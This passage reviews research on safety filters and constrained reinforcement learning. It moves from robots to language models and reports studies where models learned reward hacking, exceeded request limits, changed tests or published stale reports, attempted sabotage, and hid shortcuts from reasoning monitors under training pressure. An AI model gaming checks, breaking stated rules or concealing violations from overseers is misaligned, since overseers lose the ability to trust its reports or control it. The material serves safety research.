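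Filters that use an explicit model have the same problem. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small quadrotor with a filter that predicts its path and corrects unsafe commands. The filter's guarantee requires an upper bound on the model's error. The largest error they measured was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the bound at 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the outliers, but a bound large enough to include them would have made the filter more cautious.

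### A humanoid that gives up its balance

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a detailed simulation of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to keep every part of its body out of protected areas, which represented nearby people, but falling did not count as unsafe. In the first task, the robot followed walking commands. In the second, it was also pushed at the start of each episode.

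For comparison, they tested a locomotion policy both without a filter and with the kind of hand-designed speed filter they had used on the cart. A lower gain makes this filter stricter. Each result comes from 4,096 episodes.

| Method | Walking: safe (%) | Walking: return | Pushed: safe (%) | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37 | 2,428 | 21.53 | 123.2 |
| Hand-designed filter, gain 0 | 99.95 | 2,094 | 84.52 | 115.5 |
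| Hand-designed filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95 | 2,182 | 83.35 | 116.3 |
| Hand-designed filter, gain 1 | 99.71 | 2,362 | 78.56 | 117.1 |
| Hand-designed filter, gain 5 | 94.80 | 2,373 | 60.11 | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95 | 2,365 | 85.45 | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return and was unsafe in about 2 of the 4,096 episodes. At the same level of safety, the best hand-designed filter had an 8 percent lower return. With a gain of 1, the hand-designed filter matched FAITH's return and was unsafe in about 12 episodes, so most of FAITH's advantage disappears if a designer can accept that rate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of co-training, because the locomotion policy had not trained through the hand-designed filter.

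When the robot was pushed, FAITH was safe in 85.45 percent of episodes and the strictest hand-designed filter in 84.52 percent. With this many episodes, a difference of that size could easily be chance. FAITH's return was 31 percent lower than the filter's, a difference that chance could not easily explain.

The return is lower because the robot falls. A robot can often recover from a push by stepping in the direction it is being pushed, but a protected area may be in the way. FAITH's filter accounts only for the protected area, so it makes the robot fall away from that area instead of keeping its balance. The task reward also penalizes contact forces, most heavily on the head and hands, so the robot learns to land on its legs and torso.

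This is the intended priority if the protected area contains a person. If it contains a cardboard box, a fall may do more damage than contact. To prevent both, a designer would have to add falling to the failure set, but after a strong push there may be no action that avoids both.

In the episodes where every method entered the protected area, FAITH went in the least far, on average about 7 percent less than the next best method. The variation between episodes was much larger than this difference.

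Zhang and colleagues also ran FAITH on a physical G1, with boxes marking the protected area. The robot recovered its balance and stayed clear of the boxes after a light push, and fell away from them after a stronger one. The researchers describe these runs as qualitative demonstrations, give no safety statistics, and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delays. The robot's laser scanner updated 10 times per second and the policy acted 50 times per second, so the policy often used a slightly outdated scan.

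### Competing robots trained inside a filter

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play against each other through safety filters. In the symmetric version of their game, two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In the asymmetric version, one robot attacks and the other defends.

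The S2C method trains a safety filter first. A safety policy learns to keep the robot safe while an adversary tries to make it fail, and a safety critic learns from the same contests. The task policies then train with the finished filter in place, playing against each other and against earlier versions of themselves. The same filter stays on when they are deployed. Training the safety policy before the task policies avoids the problem of a filter that changes during task training.

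Wu and colleagues extend the separation theorem from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* to such games. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They prove that with perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players use only safe actions. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent that may take unsafe actions.

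The simulation tests compared S2C with four methods that train a single policy for both winning and safety. They also tested each of these policies with S2C's filter added after training. The table gives averages over five training runs per method, and the arrows show the change when the filter was added.

| Training method | Symmetric: wins (%) | Symmetric: safe (%) | Asymmetric: wins (%) | Asymmetric: safe (%) |
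|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Ending episodes at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |

These results support the claim that a filter can improve task performance if the task policy trains through it. Part of S2C's lead comes from avoiding violations, which lose the game. But in the symmetric game, S2C won about 20 percentage points more often than the policy trained by ending episodes at a violation, and was safe only about 6 points more often, so avoided violations can explain at most about 6 of those 20 points. The policy trained with a penalty was almost as safe as S2C once it had the same filter, but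 it won only 53.5 percent of its games.

Adding the filter only after training made three of the four policies worse at the asymmetric game. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter, much like the FAITH task policy that trained without it.

As on the simulated Circle task, the improvement must come from easier learning. Wu and colleagues saw feints and sudden turns appear earlier in S2C's training, and they suggest that, with the filter, the policy did not have to learn the safety limits through failures. S2C also had an extra training stage for its filter, so it learned from more experience overall. In the asymmetric game, its lead over the next-best method is less certain, because that method's win rate varied widely between training runs.

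S2C was still unsafe in about one game in ten, so its filter is far from the perfect one in the theorem. In the symmetric game, the win rate of S2C's strongest opponent was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, this gap was 54 to 75 points. All these opponents came from the same tournament, and one trained specifically to beat S2C might do better.

Wu and colleagues then tested the asymmetric game on a real robot against a human, with ten trials per role. S2C succeeded in 7 trials as attacker and 7 as defender, and it was safe in 17 of the 20. The policy trained by ending episodes at a violation succeeded in 5 trials as attacker and 6 as defender, and it was safe in 14 of the 20. The differences between these two policies are small enough that they could be due to chance. The penalty-trained policy succeeded in 7 of its 20 trials, which is stronger evidence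 of a difference from S2C. None of the other policies had a filter on the robot, so these trials don't separate the benefit of training with the filter from the benefit of having it on during play.

The human reached higher speeds against S2C than against any other policy. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that S2C faced harder opposition. The speeds could also have been higher because games lasted longer when the robot did not fail early, which gave the human more time to reach top speed.

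### What a filter adds on real hardware

The quadrotor flights test the benefit of training through a filter more directly, because the filter was on in every flight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and flew each one five times. The quadrotor had to follow a figure-eight path that extended beyond the permitted area. The policy trained without regard to the limits had an average return of 263.5 out of a possible 375. The best policy trained through the filter, with a penalty for corrections, averaged 316.1.

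A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking the limits reached 311.7, so on this task the penalty alone gave most of the 20 percent gain and training through the filter added little. With a correction penalty ten times as large, the policy trained through the filter reached only 305.5.

A policy trained through a filter may also depend on it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot through a filter to reach a goal among obstacles. It succeeded in 98.8 percent of tests with the filter and 38.7 percent without it. When they also rewarded the policy for proposing safe actions, it succeeded in 92.7 percent of tests without the filter. A policy trained with this reward and no filter did almost as well, at 91.9 percent. They then used the method with both filter and reward on a real humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30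 centimetres high without a filter. They report no success rates for these demonstrations.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest hardware test, which measured both safety and task performance over 4,800 goals. A robot hand had to move objects such as a knife and a wineglass into given positions without dropping them. The team first trained the task policy and froze it, then trained a filter that adds a correction to each action. The filter's reward is highest when it keeps the object in the hand without any correction.

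With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals. The share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent, so the hand missed almost four more goals for each drop avoided. But it reached an average of 42.9 goals before its first drop, or by the end of a 50-goal run if it dropped nothing, compared with 31.8 without the filter. The filter therefore improves task performance if a drop ends the job, as it would with a real wineglass, but reduces it if someone can put the object back.

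With only a wrist camera, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46, and 40 of those 46 involved the wineglass. Chuang and colleagues suspect poor perception, because the policy's estimates of the wineglass's position had large errors on the real hand but not in simulation.

The filter also seemed to do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In trials of picking up and turning objects or screwing in a lightbulb, the hand succeeded 18 times out of 25 without the filter and 12 times out of 25 with it. The difference could be due to chance, but the filter had never trained on these tasks, and the task policy was frozen, so it could not learn to adapt to the filter's corrections.

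## Language models trained for task success and safety

Task reward and safety reward also conflict when developers train language models. Developers usually train a single model on both rewards, so studies of language models are about conflict between rewards and apply only indirectly to a pair of policies. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each *token* (a word or piece of a word) is an action. When the model works as an agent, calls to software tools are also actions.

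### Separate models for reward and cost

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separated the two by training a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harm. It then maximized expected reward under a limit on expected cost, alternating between updates to the language model and to a Lagrange multiplier λ.

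In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), one part of the cost model's loss pushes the cost of the more harmful of two responses above that of the other. Another part pushes the cost above zero for responses that people labelled unsafe and below zero for those they labelled safe. Zero therefore separates safe from unsafe responses, as in the method of Sue and colleagues, but here the threshold depends on human labels and on how well the cost model generalizes from them.

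Safe RLHF also penalizes the language model for moving away from its original version. It splits this penalty evenly between reward and cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. This keeps the penalty equally strong at every λ, while cost's share of the weight rises from half at λ = 1 to 90 percent at λ = 9.

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average. If 99 percent of responses have a cost of -2 and 1 percent have a cost of 10, the average is -1.88. That satisfies a limit of 0, although one response in a hundred is seriously harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods with stricter requirements. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against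 cost while the model generates text.

### What safety training costs in reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of safety training on such models after they had learned to reason. They trained three reasoning models, all built from the same base model, for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with example answers. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. The models learned by imitating the example answers, so no safety reward was involved.

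The table gives, in percent, each model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

| Stage | s1.1: GPQA | s1.1: harmful | DeepSeek: GPQA | DeepSeek: harmful | LIMO: GPQA | LIMO: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.4 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 58.6 | 60.4 | 55.6 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 29.5 |
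| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4 | 0.8 | 40.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 1.2 |
| Then SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8 | 54.6 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 30.5 |

Reasoning training made all three models more harmful, and safety training then made all three worse at reasoning. s1.1's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell by 30.91 points after safety training with DirectRefusal, which left it below the base model, and by 7.09 points with SafeChain. The SafeChain result is uncertain because one of the tests, AIME24, has only 30 questions, and three more wrong answers on it account for almost half of the average loss.

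Huang and colleagues conclude that either dataset can restore safety, but SafeChain did not do so for LIMO. After training on SafeChain, LIMO scored 8 points lower on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers. This result does not fit the term "safety tax", which suggests that a model becomes safer in exchange for the lost reasoning.

The large loss with DirectRefusal may come from the form of the data, since a model trained on short, fixed reasoning may learn to reason briefly about everything, including mathematics. Training a control model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would test this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off, so brevity is probably not the whole explanation.

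Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data does less damage if it resembles the model's own output. The SafeChain data came from a larger DeepSeek model, and training on it lowered the smaller DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point. But it also reduced that model's harmful answers by less than 9 points, so the model may have learned little from it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that methods for reducing it still leave a small one. One such method, RPSA, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training, which resembles the use of separate parameters for task and safety in control. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the safety stage. After a warm-up on safety reasoning, it selects training samples of moderate difficulty and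 rewards the model based on several automatic checks. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. Under that definition, a single method that causes no drop would refute the claim that the tax is inevitable.

### What task training costs in safety

Some task training leaves safety intact. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. Reasoning improved, and safety stayed the same or improved on five benchmarks of adversarial prompts. The paper also derives upper bounds on the loss of safety when training limits how far the model diverges from its original version.

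Pinsker's inequality shows why such bounds exist. If the divergence on a prompt is D, the probability of any kind of response can change by at most the square root of D/2. With D = 0.02, a model that answered a harmful question 5 percent of the time could do so at most 15 percent of the time afterwards. However, this applies only to prompts on which the divergence is small. In a training run on mathematics problems, the divergence is measured on those problems, and it could be larger on harmful questions.

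Harmful behavior earns no reward on a mathematics problem, but results are worse when the training environment rewards shortcuts. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) gave a model knowledge of *reward hacking* (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend), then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack the rewards, and it also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. Safety training on chat-like prompts produced aligned behavior on chat-like tests.

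The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread from minor to serious cases. After a model was trained on examples of reward hacking that did little harm, its rate of successful reward hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were synthetic and similarly structured, which probably helped the behavior transfer.

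### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

In these experiments, it is hard to tell how much reward a violation earned or whether the model could have done as well without it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which both are known. The instructions state the rule, and the agent can complete the task without breaking it, but the course of action that earns the most reward breaks the rule.

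In the API tasks, the agent completes jobs with local computation and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The service still answers requests beyond the limit, and these extra requests produce real additional work. In the Allocation tasks, the agent distributes a resource over several periods and can overspend the authorized total. In the Validation tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report, but it can also change the tests or publish an old report. The score depends on the report, so the score can rise without any repairs.

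A program confirms the conflict in each task before it is used. The program runs one compliant course of action that reaches the basic goal, calculates the highest score any compliant course could earn (or an upper bound on it), and runs a violating course that scores higher than that. In one billing task, the best compliant score was 0.87 and a violating course earned 0.91.

Code also detects violations, using a record of everything the agent did. Requests count towards the limit whichever account the agent uses, and a billing credit does not erase them. Publishing an invalid report still counts as a violation if the agent later replaces it with a valid one. The agent cannot change these checks. Shen calls a violation profitable if the attempt also scored above the compliant maximum.

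Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with GRPO. The table compares three versions of the model on the API tasks, with 48 attempts per version under each permission. The penalty in the last column is subtracted from the reward of any attempt that breaks a rule.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation (%) | 27.1 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
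| Attempts with a profitable violation (%) | 12.5 | 70.8 | 0 |
| Task completed without violation (%) | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| Work done under the request limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when more requests are allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on task reward alone made the model more capable and less safe. On tasks that allowed more requests, it did more work and broke no rules, so a test of that kind would show only the improvement. On the Validation tasks, however, the number of attempts with violations rose from 1 in 48 to all 48, while the actual repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208, even in a version with looser rules.

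Before training on task reward, the model broke no rules in 36 attempts at nine API tasks. After training, it broke rules in 32 of 36 attempts.

### How many conflict tasks it takes

Each task has a second version with the same work and score but a looser permission. This version allows the extra requests, so the task and the rule do not conflict. Shen varied the share of conflict tasks in training by mixing the two versions.

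After equal amounts of training on the same 64 cases, the policy trained with 25 percent conflict tasks committed profitable violations in 18.8 percent of its API attempts, compared with 81.3 percent for the policy trained only on conflict tasks. On Allocation, the rates were 25.0 and 37.5 percent, a difference of six attempts in 48 that could be due to chance.

The advantage of the mixture did not last. After 128 updates, the policy with 25 percent conflict tasks reached rates of 97.9 percent on API and 83.3 percent on Allocation. By then it had trained on 256 task instances, including 64 conflict tasks, as many as the other policy had trained on in the earlier comparison. On API, diluting the conflict tasks therefore seems to have only delayed the shortcut. On Allocation, the number of conflict tasks can't fully explain the higher rate, because 64 of them had led to a rate of only 37.5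 percent in the undiluted training. The ordinary tasks may have contributed by rewarding the agent for using more of the resource.

This result is less surprising given that GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. If one attempt at a conflict task uses a shortcut and earns more reward than the rest, training makes that shortcut more likely. The ordinary tasks can't cancel this effect because they never penalize the shortcut.

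### What the penalty achieved

Shen's penalty subtracts λ once from the final reward if the record contains any violation. The best policy then follows the rules exactly when

λ > best violating score - best compliant score.

In the billing task, the gap is at least 0.04. Shen set λ to 1 throughout, which is about as large as the gap can be if scores lie between 0 and 1, as the reported scores do. Violations on the API tasks became rarer than before any training, and the model still learned to use extra requests when they were allowed. In that case, it did slightly less work (0.965) than the version trained on task reward alone (0.999). The difference was larger under the request limit, but it is not a loss in the same sense because much of the extra work by the version trained on task reward alone was unauthorized.

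The deduction is the same for one violation as for ten, so an agent that has already broken a rule gets no further deduction for breaking it again. This could matter in long tasks.

The penalty worked much less well on a model that had already learned the shortcuts. When Shen continued training such a model with task reward alone, it broke the request limit in 44 of 48 API attempts, and with the penalty added it still did so in 34. Normalization may be part of the reason, as it was for the lava penalty of Girgis and colleagues. If all eight attempts at a task break the rule, all eight lose the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the penalty. At a violation rate of 92 percent, this would happen in about half of all groups if attempts were independent. A penalty present from the start avoids this problem because most groups early in training still contain compliant attempts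 to reinforce.

Shen also tested whether the learned caution carried over to new kinds of task. In one set, the agent had to publish a finished product with current test evidence and approval while the requirements changed. All three models tested did the full work. The model trained with the penalty on API and Allocation tasks completed 89.1 percent of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1 percent for the model trained on task reward alone and 67.2 percent for the untrained model.

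Other transfers were weaker. When the same release tasks also involved changing permissions for an outside vendor, the rates were 56.3 percent with the penalty, 45.3 percent with task reward alone and 42.2 percent before training. With 64 attempts each, these differences could be due to chance. A model trained with the penalty on Validation tasks broke the rules in 39 of 62 attempts at new Allocation tasks, as often as the untrained model. The version trained on task reward alone did so in 46. Here the penalty seems to have kept task training from making the model less safe, without making it safer than before training.

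All of these results come from one small model. Each comparison uses a single trained policy per method, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary if training were repeated. Shen expects stronger models to start out safer but leaves open whether task training would change them more or less.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Shen's checks use the record of the agent's actions. Developers often rely instead on indirect signs of a violation, such as what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers a small training run that Google analyzed to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

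During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them.

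The scores from Shen's billing task show what can go wrong when a penalty depends on what the model writes. Suppose the penalty is 1 and applies either to every shortcut or only to those the model mentions.

| Course | Task reward | Reward, penalty on the shortcut | Reward, penalty on mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Take the shortcut and mention it | 0.91 | -0.09 | -0.09 |
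| Take the shortcut silently | 0.91 | -0.09 | 0.91 |

Following the rule is the best policy if the penalty applies to the shortcut itself, but if it applies only to mentioning the shortcut, the best policy is to take the shortcut without mentioning it, even with a penalty of 100. A penalty can make compliance optimal only if it applies to the violation, not just to a sign of it that the model can suppress.

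In principle, even an imperfect check of the actions can be enough to deter silent shortcuts. If the check catches a shortcut with probability d, the penalty must exceed the gap in reward divided by d. For a gap of 0.04 and a 1 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 4. But the model may learn which shortcuts the check misses, and as d approaches 0 for those, the required penalty grows without limit.

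### Which results from control carry over

The proofs about fixed penalties also apply to tasks like Shen's, where code can detect every violation and scores have a known range. The condition on λ compares the best safe return with the best unsafe return, as Massiani and colleagues do. It is simpler here because the full penalty is applied at the end of the task, without discounting. As in their work, a fixed λ may be too small if later tasks have much larger rewards.

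A safety filter is possible in such tasks too. For the API tasks, it could add the requests in a proposed call to those already used and block the call if the total exceeds the allowance. Every state within the allowance has a safe action, because the agent can always refrain from making a request, so the filter would meet the definition of a perfect filter. The separation theorem of Oh and colleagues then implies that a policy trained with the filter on task reward alone could match the best score of any compliant policy. The filter needs the full history of requests as part of the state, since the current account balance might not show them all. Shen left forbidden actions possible to study what training does when nothing blocks them.

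Most rules for language models are hard to write as code. No program can list all harmful answers, so the failure set is unknown, and a cost model such as the one in Safe RLHF has to estimate it. The guarantees for learned safety values assume a bound on the largest error, which nobody can establish for every possible text. The duality results for Lagrange multipliers still apply to the estimated cost, but they limit only the average estimated cost, and the true harm may be higher.

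Training a language model against a cost model favors answers that earn high reward and that the cost model wrongly rates as safe, just as the cart parks wherever its filter wrongly permits it to. The cost model's error rate may therefore be much higher on the trained model's answers than on ordinary ones.

The fallback also differs between chat and agent tasks. In a conversation, a model can usually refuse, which serves the same purpose as braking. An agent that stops halfway may already have published an invalid report or sent data it had no permission to share. In another of Shen's tests, the approval to publish changed the rules for the evidence. An agent that treated the approval as final and published immediately broke the new rules and could not undo the violation. The model trained with the penalty completed 62.5 percent of these attempts without a violation, compared with 27.1 percent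 for the model trained on task reward alone.
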